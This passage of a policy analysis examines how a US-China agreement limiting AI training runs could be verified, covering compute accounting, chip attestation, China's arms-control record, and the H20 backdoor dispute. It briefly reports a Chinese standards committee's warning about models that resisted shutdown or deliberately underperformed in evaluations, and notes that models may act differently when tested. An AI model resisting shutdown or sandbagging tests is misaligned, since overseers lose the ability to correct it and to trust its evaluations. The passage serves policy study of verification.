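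### What the verifying state would still know

The United States could still monitor Russia's nuclear forces to some extent without New START inspections. Nearly five years after the last inspection, and almost two years after Russia stopped sending data, the US State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. However, the department could not certify that Russia was complying, and Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty was tolerable because a few extra warheads made little difference to the balance between two arsenals of that size, and the department did not consider Russia's violations a threat to national security.

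An AI agreement would leave the verifying state with different evidence, depending on which method the host had stopped.

| What stops | What the verifying state still has | What it no longer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Chip counts from the last visit, and satellite images of buildings and power lines | Which chips have arrived or left, and what any of them are doing |
| Attestations | Signed records of what the chips ran until the last report | What they run now, and whether the host has extracted their keys |
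| Proofs | Proofs about earlier models, which it can check again at any time, and commitments the host can't change | Anything about later models |

Proofs provide the most lasting record. An old warhead count becomes less accurate as the host moves warheads, but a sound proof that a particular model stayed under the limit remains true of that model. The proof doesn't cover later models, so it does little to reassure a state worried about the next one.

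Chip attestations could give the earliest warning that a host has stopped cooperating. If chips report every day, the verifying state notices within a day that the reports have stopped, whereas a host that intends to refuse inspectors may not have to reveal this until their next visit. A fault or a cut cable would look much the same at first, so an agreement would need a quick way to tell a technical failure from a deliberate stop.

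Either kind of knowledge would become outdated faster than it did with missiles. Loading many warheads onto missiles takes visible work at known bases, while a forbidden training run can start on chips that are already installed and drawing power. In the illustrative agreement with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a host with 50,000 declared chips could reach the limit in about 58 days. That figure assumes the verifying state had accounted for all the chips' time before checks ended. In the earlier example, it had not confirmed 2.8 million chip-days, which was just too few for a forbidden run. A host that had secretly used all of them on one run would need only two more days to reach the limit. Compute accounting that is adequate while checks continue may therefore give almost no warning when they end.

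The gap would also be hard to close afterwards. If Iran readmits inspectors and shows them its uranium, they can weigh it, but chips that have been running for 18 months don't show what they computed unless something kept a record. In that time, 50,000 chips could complete nine runs at the limit. As a partial remedy, the host could keep publishing dated commitments to its chips' activity logs during a suspension, without revealing the logs. If it later returned to the agreement, it could open the commitments to show that it had complied. This would require about as little of the host as the launch notices that Russia continued to send. It would work only if the chips still produced accurate logs while nobody was checking them, and a host that had broken the rules could decline to open the commitments.

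The only technical method that would keep working against the host's wishes is a lock on the chips. They could require a new digital permission every few weeks, which the verifying state would withhold if the checks stopped. The host might eventually find a way around the lock, but it would lose computing time while it tried. However, accepting the lock would give a rival the power to shut down the host's data centres in the kind of crisis that led Russia to suspend New START.

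## What has China said and done about being checked?

China has admitted foreign inspectors to chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites, but it has never agreed to limits on its nuclear forces that another state could check. Since 2023, Chinese leaders have called for testing, monitoring and human control of AI. In their main statements, they have neither accepted nor ruled out verification by another state.

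### China's record in arms control

Chinese governments have long argued that states should be open about their intentions first and their capabilities second. China promised in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons and has repeated the promise ever since, but it does not publish the number of its warheads. It usually defends this secrecy by arguing that a weaker state loses some of its protection if a stronger one learns how many missiles the weaker state has and where they are. Openness about intentions gives a rival little to verify, because inspectors can't observe them. Inspectors could check a ban on large training runs, but only by learning a good deal about how much computing power China has.

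In the negotiations on a comprehensive nuclear test ban, which ended in 1996, China accepted on-site inspection in principle but tried to make it rare. It did not want states to base requests on their own intelligence, because the United States had a large advantage there. It also wanted each inspection to need approval from a large majority of the treaty's executive council. The final text requires 30 of the 51 council members to vote for an inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it. China and the United States have both signed the test ban but not ratified it. The treaty has not entered into force, so no state can yet request an inspection. China hosts several of the treaty's monitoring stations, much as Khrushchev was willing to accept automatic seismic stations but not inspectors.

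A 1993 incident gave China a reason to distrust accusations based on American intelligence. The United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors found no such ingredients, and the United States did not apologise. An AI agreement would create the same distrust if it let one side demand a visit to a data centre based on satellite images that it would not share.

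China nevertheless joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1997, and the convention's inspectors regularly visit its chemical industry. They also monitor the destruction of chemical shells that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War, so China has its own reasons to want the inspectorate to work. This is the best evidence that China will tolerate foreign inspectors at commercial sites, at least when they come from an international body and other members admit them too. It is weaker evidence that China would accept inspectors from a rival government, or inspections of sites that its armed forces use.

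*Local detours on a narrow path*, an online essay on how AI treaties might fail, points out that the IAEA also inspects in China. But China is one of the five states that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so it chose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and the inspectors do not check its weapons programme.

China has been least willing to accept limits on the weapons themselves. When the first Trump administration asked it to join nuclear talks with Russia, Beijing refused, saying its arsenal was far smaller. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said in 2020 that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. More modest arms-control talks with Washington began in November 2023, but China suspended them eight months later over American arms sales to Taiwan. In Shenzhen in November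 2026, Xi, Trump and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it does not commit China to any limits.

Some of this reluctance would probably carry over to AI. Compute accounting would show Washington how many advanced chips China has, and therefore how well American export controls are working. But setting the same ceiling on training runs for every country might suit China better than nuclear limits did, because it would restrict the country with the most computing power first.

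### What Beijing has said about AI

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and for a testing system based on levels of risk, in its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). These demands come closest to verification, but the ministry addressed them to the organisations that develop AI and did not say whether a foreign state might do the reviewing. It also supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI, without saying whether the institution should have inspectors.

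The ministry's references to sovereignty are weaker evidence of opposition to inspection than they may look. In 2023 it asked suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to, a complaint about foreign technology companies. It also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", evidently referring to American chip controls. Neither passage concerns access to Chinese data centres, although a Chinese negotiator could easily extend the sovereignty argument to cover it.

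Two years later, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, added practical proposals for tracing the use of AI services, creating a common system of standards for computing power, and setting up "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test results instead of repeating the tests. This could save developers a lot of work, but it is almost the opposite of verification, because the receiving state relies on the other side's certificate. It would be a form of verification only if that state could check how the tests were done. The proposal appears in a passage about helping developing countries build their AI capacity, so it was probably not an offer to the United States.

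In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi put more emphasis on loss of control (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*). He called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" and for constantly improving the measures that keep AI under human control. He also wanted countries to coordinate their technical standards and reach a "consensus-based global governance framework" soon. But he did not say who would monitor whom, and he warned against stretching the idea of national security too far in AI. He announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. He presented it as a response to developing countries' needs and gave it no inspection role.

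Chinese technical officials have described the dangers more concretely. In September 2026, TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, warned that AI development might outpace people's ability to anticipate and control it. It also discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or deliberately underperformed in evaluations. MIRI, an American research institute that wants an international agreement on AI, quotes the warning and more than a dozen other Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Although MIRI was looking for encouraging evidence, none of the official statements it quotes mentions verification.

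The TC260 warning matters for verification because, if a model can underperform on purpose, a foreign state has less reason to trust a certificate that the model passed its tests, even when the tester was honest.

### The dialogue and the Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. On 20 September, before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare. They discussed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

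The two governments announced the result separately a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, reproduces both versions. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese version calls it AI. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

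Neither version commits either government to limit anything or to let the other check. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents the channel would cover and what each side would have to tell the other.

An incident channel also doesn't let a government verify what the other tells it. If an AI agent from one country broke into a military network in the other, the first government could use the channel to say that it had not ordered the attack, but the second would have only its word. A signed log of what the agent did would make the denial more credible, if the second government trusted the device that produced it. Chinese and American security experts had warned of a similar scenario that month. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes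 it: an AI system interferes with nuclear command networks and leaves a government minutes to decide whether the other country has attacked.

The channel would also depend on China answering it. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for its design, notes that China left a military hotline dormant during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and again during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, though it had not formally suspended the hotline either time. After the Pelosi visit, China also cancelled several related military talks to show its displeasure. These episodes and the suspension of the arms-control talks in 2024 suggest that China, like Russia, treats technical contacts as something it can withdraw in a political dispute. An agreement that depended on regular Chinese cooperation would therefore be most likely to break down when Washington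 most wanted information.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also said he opposed strong regulations meant to control and suppress the technology and would not allow them. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' positions.

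The November exchange produced an oral agreement on guardrails that nobody has defined. Xinhua's account mentions neither the guardrails nor a session of the new dialogue. It reports that the two governments will draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, which could eventually include AI. Three days before the summit, Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

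It is easy to read too much into China's silence on verification. States usually negotiate checks once they have a rule in mind to enforce, and neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed a limit on AI development to the other. Beijing has also had no need to reveal its terms. Chinese officials have been more specific about hidden controls in foreign hardware, as in the 2025 dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip, but that dispute was about a product on the Chinese market and involved no agreement that needed verifying.

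### Scholars who want proof before trust

Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes the clearest Chinese argument for verification in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong rejects the common advice that China and the United States should rebuild trust before cooperating, arguing that the Cold War powers checked each other without waiting for trust.

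Dong wants independent testers to examine a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as writing attack code or deceiving people, using tests that others can repeat. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. An outside party could receive cryptographic proof of some of these facts without seeing the model's weights or data. Dong also wants scientists from China, the United States and other countries to decide together which abilities to test and what evidence to require.

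Dong spends much of the article objecting to who sets the rules now. American institutions write most of the standards that American companies apply to their own models, and Dong thinks terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy. The main example is Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic first released only to selected institutions. Dong argues that such access depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. But Dong also acknowledges the American view that a safety pledge without outside verification offers little reassurance, "however sincere it may be". An evaluation that China helped to design might address both concerns.

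In the illustrative agreement, the independent tests Dong proposes would help to catch a developer who declared a run but skipped the safety tests. They would do little to catch a run at a secret site, because a tester has to know that a model exists. Dong does not ask China to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres or to report its stock of chips, and does not say whose cryptographic standards the proofs would use. China has its own rules on such standards. The claim that cryptography can already prove "that something happened" is easier to defend for a short record than for a whole training run. In 2023 Shavit thought that proving a whole run would take far too much computation.

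Dong argues that verification must be continuous and must assume that states will try to evade it, because AI models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. This standard is demanding for China too, though the only AI companies the article criticises are American.

In November twelve authors from China, the United States and Europe published a broader paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), through the Safe AI Forum, an organisation that promotes international cooperation on AI safety. The paper draws on past cooperation to explore the possibilities and limits of verification between the US and China. It also examines how to turn general goals into claims that can be checked. For example, "keep AI under human control" is too vague to check, but "this model passed these tests before release" is specific enough.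 The paper divides verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, which seem to correspond roughly to people examining an organisation, cryptographic evidence, and monitoring of chips and data centres.

Shih and colleagues call the three approaches complementary and do not present any as ready for the two governments to adopt. The mechanisms differ in maturity, and finding "practical, mutually acceptable arrangements" will require more research, testing, and contact with public authorities and industry. They also want the two countries to develop verification methods in a way that both can trust, which is close to Daley's advice on joint testing. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, had already identified verification research as suitable for cooperation. Saad Siddiqui and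 Sören Mindermann worked on both that paper and the Safe AI Forum paper.

### How much do the scholars tell us about the state?

Chinese scholars who study these questions are closer to the government than most of their Western counterparts, which makes their writing more informative but harder to interpret. The foreign ministry relies heavily on outside experts for AI, including those at another Tsinghua institute. Dong's centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since 2019, according to the centre's June 2026 essay collection. Dong and Lu Chuanying, one of the Safe AI Forum authors, both contributed to the collection. AsiaOne reports that the expert dialogue behind the September warning helps inform official discussions.

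Policy followed such advice in one modest case. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, recommended that the two countries cooperate on research into AI risks and concentrate on crisis management in security matters. A year later the governments agreed to create an incident channel. However, Bessent had pressed for the channel, so the Chinese literature may have had little to do with it. An incident channel is also much easier to accept than a foreign inspection, because a state reveals only what it chooses to.

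Chinese scholars have so far gone well beyond the government on verification. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen came three months after Dong's article and did not take up its argument. Dong wrote in English, and an article for foreign readers lets the Chinese government see how Washington responds without committing itself to anything. The article shows that a scholar at a prominent Chinese institution can openly recommend outside verification, and that cryptographic evidence is easier to propose there than inspectors. We can learn very little from it about what the army or the security services would allow.

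Some American specialists expect less, including Sheehan (2026), who argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and proposes "AI safety in parallel" instead. Each country would act separately, so neither would make the other a promise that needs checking. Joint research on verification would still be useful, because it takes years and the governments may want the results at short notice.

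### Who would answer for China?

China would also need an agency that could carry out any promise to cooperate. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. In China, the ministries that can give orders lack specialists in testing advanced models, and those specialists generally have no authority over ministries. The table below applies the paper's account of the Chinese system to verification.

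| Chinese body | What it could contribute | What stands in its way |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry | Negotiators, and experience from the 2024 AI talks in Geneva | Too little technical capacity, and no power to direct the army or economic ministries |
| Cyberspace Administration | A register of generative AI services, and security assessments of large models | Its main concerns are online content, algorithms and data |
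| National Development and Reform Commission | Influence over data-centre planning and the supply of chips | It is not mainly a technical agency and does not focus on model safety |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Contacts with leading developers, and members that test models | It is a network without government authority and does no testing itself |
| Army and security services | Control over the most sensitive sites | They rarely deal directly with foreign negotiators on AI |

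The association, known as CnAISDA, is the body foreigners most often take for China's counterpart to CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Its members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called CnAISDA's creation pivotal but expected it to face substantial challenges at home and growing geopolitical tensions. The United States has put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. American officials might therefore hesitate to exchange testing tools with one of the Chinese institutions best able to use them.

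Each kind of verification would need a different combination of these bodies. For an inspection under the illustrative agreement, China would have to know how many chips each declared site holds, obtain the training records from the company and clear foreign visitors with the security services. The army would also have to agree if it rented part of the site. A cryptographic proof would need less coordination, because the company could produce it and a Chinese laboratory could check the matching American proof on its own computers. This may be one reason cryptographic evidence appeals to a university scholar. But somebody with authority would still have to confirm that the company had declared all its models.

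Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent. The IAEA works in China alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the National Nuclear Safety Administration, both within ministries led by the Communist Party. *Local detours on a narrow path* suggests that AI governance could borrow this arrangement, but warns that Chinese regulators often lack the independence or power to enforce even national law. If foreign inspectors could see the evidence for themselves, the regulators' lack of power would matter more than their lack of independence, because inspectors would rely on them to make companies and military units grant access.

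China also needs this capacity to check other states. Chinese researchers have argued that they can't assess a model's safety without access to it, but Asia Society expects Washington to see requests for access as attempts to obtain American technology. A body with recognised testers and clear rules for handling secrets would make such requests easier to grant, but it would not be enough if Washington believed that the testers also advised Chinese developers.

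Asia Society expects the two governments to spend at least one or two years building a loose set of arrangements, starting with narrow risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It suggests watching which department each government puts in charge. For the Geneva talks in 2024, Beijing sent the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms-control department. Sending the next delegation under the arms-control department would be a better sign that China was thinking about verification than another general call for AI to remain under human control.

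## Would China accept roots of trust in US-designed chips?

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to explain possible backdoors in a chip sold to China. Nvidia said there were none. Even if that is true, the designer of a chip that attests to its own behaviour has considerable power over the chip's owner.

### Who vouches for the chip

Attestation relies on a secret key, which the maker usually puts into each chip during manufacture, for instance by permanently setting tiny fuses. The chip can sign messages with this key, but no software should be able to read it. If the maker generated the key outside the chip, it could have kept a copy, and an owner in Shanghai could not find out. The designer, or a government that can compel it, could then use the copy to sign reports that seem to come from the owner's chip. Such reports could falsely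 show that a host had broken the agreement by running a forbidden program.

The designer next signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Anyone who checks the chip's reports relies on this certificate, and ultimately on a master key that the designer holds. The designer could refuse to certify a foreign buyer's chips. It could also certify a key that isn't in any chip, which would let an ordinary computer pose as a rack of AI chips. A false certificate would do little harm to a Chinese owner, but it would worry China if China were checking American data centres.

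The designer also signs the firmware, the built-in software that the chip runs first, and secure boot stops the owner from installing its own version. The designer could sign an update with a hidden function, but it would still have to get the update onto the chip, and a cautious owner might refuse all updates.

A chip whose owner refuses updates could fail when somebody checks it. Nvidia describes how such checks work in its introduction to Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring data centres. A program on the owner's server collects measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, signed by the chip, and sends them to Nvidia's attestation service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand and are meant to confirm that each chip is up to date and has not been tampered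 with. Nvidia could fail a chip that nobody has tampered with by changing the reference values. A foreign government could run its own checking service, but that service would still need Nvidia's certificates and reference values.

Whoever issues a chip's certificate can normally revoke it, for example after someone has extracted the chip's key. The chip keeps computing, but anyone who checks it will stop trusting its reports. If an agreement relied on attestation, the United States could make thousands of Chinese chips look unaccounted for without touching them, unless the treaty took the power to revoke away from the designer.

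A designer needs no backdoor for most of this. A Chinese official could believe Nvidia's denial completely and still object.

### Locating, monitoring and disabling a chip

American proposals for chip security would add other functions to attestation, and each exposes a Chinese owner to a different risk.

| Function | What Nvidia offered by December 2026 | What a Chinese owner would risk |
|---|---|---|
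| Reporting location | Part of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia is making compulsory for some foreign cloud companies | Exposing smuggled chips, and sites that an enemy might attack |
| Reporting usage | Part of Fleet Intelligence | Showing a rival when large training runs start and stop |
| Remote disabling | None, according to Nvidia | Losing data centres in a crisis |

Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location partly from the time its messages take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's answer reaches a server in Singapore within five milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. The owner can delay an answer but, without the chip's key, can't make it arrive sooner.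 This method is precise enough for export controls, which depend on the country a chip is in. To verify a limit on training runs, a state needs to know which building the chip is in and what it is computing.

Usage data would help more with that. Fleet Intelligence collects data on power, temperature, memory and how busy each chip is. Thousands of chips working at full load for weeks are a fair sign of a large training run. Nvidia has made the program that runs on the owner's server open source, so customers can see what it sends. The program can read data but can't change anything on the machine. This answers some of the worry about spying, but it doesn't make the usage figures hard to fake, since the owner controls the server that supplies them.

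TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes Nvidia as saying that neither it nor any "remote actor" can switch off its chips. A chip can report its location without an off switch, but the company that signs the firmware could add one later, so China would need some assurance about future firmware as well.

### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location features to ensure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern".

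China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July that the makers of some foreign chips might have built in backdoors that let them control a device remotely or collect its data. It suggested using Chinese chips and operating systems for the most confidential posts. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's announcement, which gave these grounds:

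- Serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light.
- American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported advanced chips.
- American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material, but it did not identify a specific flaw. Two of its grounds were American proposals or statements, so the regulator was using the Chip Security Act as evidence against American chips before Congress had voted on it.

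An Nvidia spokesperson replied the same evening that the company's chips had no backdoors and did not offer "any means for remote access or control by anyone". Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* made a longer case, mainly to Americans who wanted such controls. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and users lost confidence. Nvidia distinguished permanent hardware controls, which it called a gift to hackers, from optional software that the customer controls.

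Under Chinese law the summons was not a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for Nvidia. A formal cybersecurity review would have been much more serious. The regulator began one on the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced less than two months later that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

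China's unease about foreign roots of trust is older than either dispute. In the 2000s an industry group led by American companies standardised the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip that stores keys and attests to the software on a computer. China wrote its own standard, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which does much the same job with Chinese algorithms. Chinese engineers evidently accepted attestation itself, and the dispute was over who would design and control it.

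In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. The rule applied to every foreign chip, whether or not it could report its location.

### The bill and the market up to December 2026

The American chip industry opposed the bill, arguing that tracking might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, gave a different account on 12 November in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

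Nvidia's later actions make Foster's account easier to believe. In December 2025 Nvidia described the tool that became Fleet Intelligence as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. These customers can no longer decline, which weakens the distinction Nvidia drew between hardware traps and optional software. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement departed from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

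Nvidia was by then under heavy pressure. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned and returned within 11 days. Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, Marketplace, 2026). The same day the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the chip bills for the first time (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026).

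The Chip Security Act will probably now become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed. The act would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or stock checks for exported advanced AI chips. A companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

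The Chip Security Act may turn out milder than its reputation in Beijing suggests. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", but periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site would count as one. The department could therefore enforce the law without requiring any change to the chips. But Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips. If the chip itself had to check for a valid licence, that would amount to remote disabling.

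China objected as soon as the chip measures were on their way into the defence bill, denouncing them in July 2026 as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Beijing also withheld approval for about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of chips from the same generation, Hopper, in the third quarter under American licences, then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

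Chinese companies clearly wanted more US-designed chips. Nvidia had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, by one analyst's estimate. When Washington restricted Chinese use of data centres abroad in November 2026, Tencent's president said, "It sets everyone back in China", and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans.

Other Chinese companies bought smuggled chips or rented chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that about 22 per cent of the computing power of Chinese AI companies comes from smuggled chips and another 24 per cent from Nvidia chips rented abroad (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, in Korean). A company that rents chips in Malaysia relies on a foreign operator as well as Nvidia's root of trust, so it is more exposed than if it ran its own H20s in Shenzhen. These companies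 evidently thought the computing power was worth the risk.

### Fear, industrial policy or bargaining?

If China's government sincerely fears backdoors, better-designed chips might persuade it to accept them. If it mainly wants to build up its own chipmakers, it would resist American chips however safe they were, but it might accept checks that worked on any chip. If it is objecting to gain leverage, it might drop the objection in exchange for looser export controls.

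There is good evidence that China's fear of backdoors is genuine. Before the summons, the Ministry of State Security had advised only officials in the most confidential posts to use Chinese equipment. The American proposals that the regulator cited were real. Nvidia itself argued that built-in controls were dangerous and would destroy users' trust. Alibaba's and Tencent's willingness to use American chips is weak evidence against that fear, because a company that trains chatbots has less to lose from a backdoor than an army does.

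China's restrictions were broader than fear of backdoors would explain, though. They covered data centres with some state funding, many of which do nothing secret. China also let in billions of dollars' worth of Hopper chips while holding back 600,000 others of the same generation. A backdoor would be equally dangerous in either group, so a government worried only about backdoors would have little reason to treat them differently. Admitting only some of the chips would fit an effort to ease a shortage without ruining the market for domestic chips.

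If an H200 counts as one H100, the shipment of 600,000 chips equalled about an eighth of the computing power that the Institute for Progress expects Chinese AI companies to have at the end of 2026 (4.6 million H100s' worth). Beijing was apparently prepared to give up that much computing power for the sake of its own industry. American officials had given it another motive in 2025 by defending H20 sales partly as a way to slow Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. Geopolitechs noted that Chinese scepticism about the H20 rose sharply after those remarks.

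Security and industrial policy are also hard to separate inside the Chinese government. The 13 ministries that can start a cybersecurity review include the Ministry of State Security and the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles industrial planning. The two could support the same restriction for different reasons.

The main evidence that China's objections are a bargaining tactic is their timing. The H20 summons came during trade talks, and the Micron ruling led the US commerce secretary and the Senate majority leader to talk directly with Beijing. Chip controls were in dispute again when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over them (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). But China's commerce ministry denied asking for the H20 ban to be lifted. A country that mainly wanted better access to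 American chips would also be unlikely to turn away so many of them, although China may have been holding out for Blackwells.

Fear and industrial policy together best explain the record, though bargaining is an occasional benefit. If so, China would refuse American roots of trust at military and government sites on any terms. It might accept them at commercial sites that already run American chips, if nobody could disable the chips remotely and Chinese engineers ran the checking service for their own side. But an agreement limited to those sites would cover a shrinking share of China's computing power.

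### The cost of using the same features to police exports

A location feature built for export enforcement helps the United States catch chips it doesn't want China to have, but one built for arms control has to make China willing to report chips. The two uses conflict most directly over smuggled chips.

If 22 per cent of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents are smuggled, China has about a million smuggled H100-equivalents. At the rate assumed for the illustrative agreement, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days, so the verifying state would have to count them. Hiding the chips would break the agreement. But if China declared them and let them attest, Washington would get each chip's serial number, which investigators could trace to the dealers who supplied it, exposing China's supply routes. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the export controls have raised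 the value of the other secrets that verification would reveal.

A treaty could address this with an amnesty, in which the United States promised not to use the declarations to enforce its export laws. The mood in Congress makes that difficult. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the chip bills, told the December hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged".

Export enforcement also gives people a reason to attack the features years before a treaty could use them. A smuggler who learns to fake a chip's location may have learned to extract its key, which protects every other report the chip makes. Export enforcement also ties the designer more closely to the American state. Along with its tracking rule, Nvidia announced a new intelligence team that includes former government employees and will work with the American intelligence community. This is a sensible response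 to smuggling, but it makes Nvidia's assurances about its chips less convincing to a Chinese ministry.

People who favour building on these features can reasonably reply that no companies will develop secure attestation for a treaty that doesn't exist, whereas export enforcement gives them a customer now. Since new on-chip features take years to spread, waiting for a treaty would mean starting late. Engineers could keep the secure hardware and later change who receives the reports, who runs the checks and who may revoke a certificate. Fleet Intelligence's published code is a small start, since foreign experts can read it.

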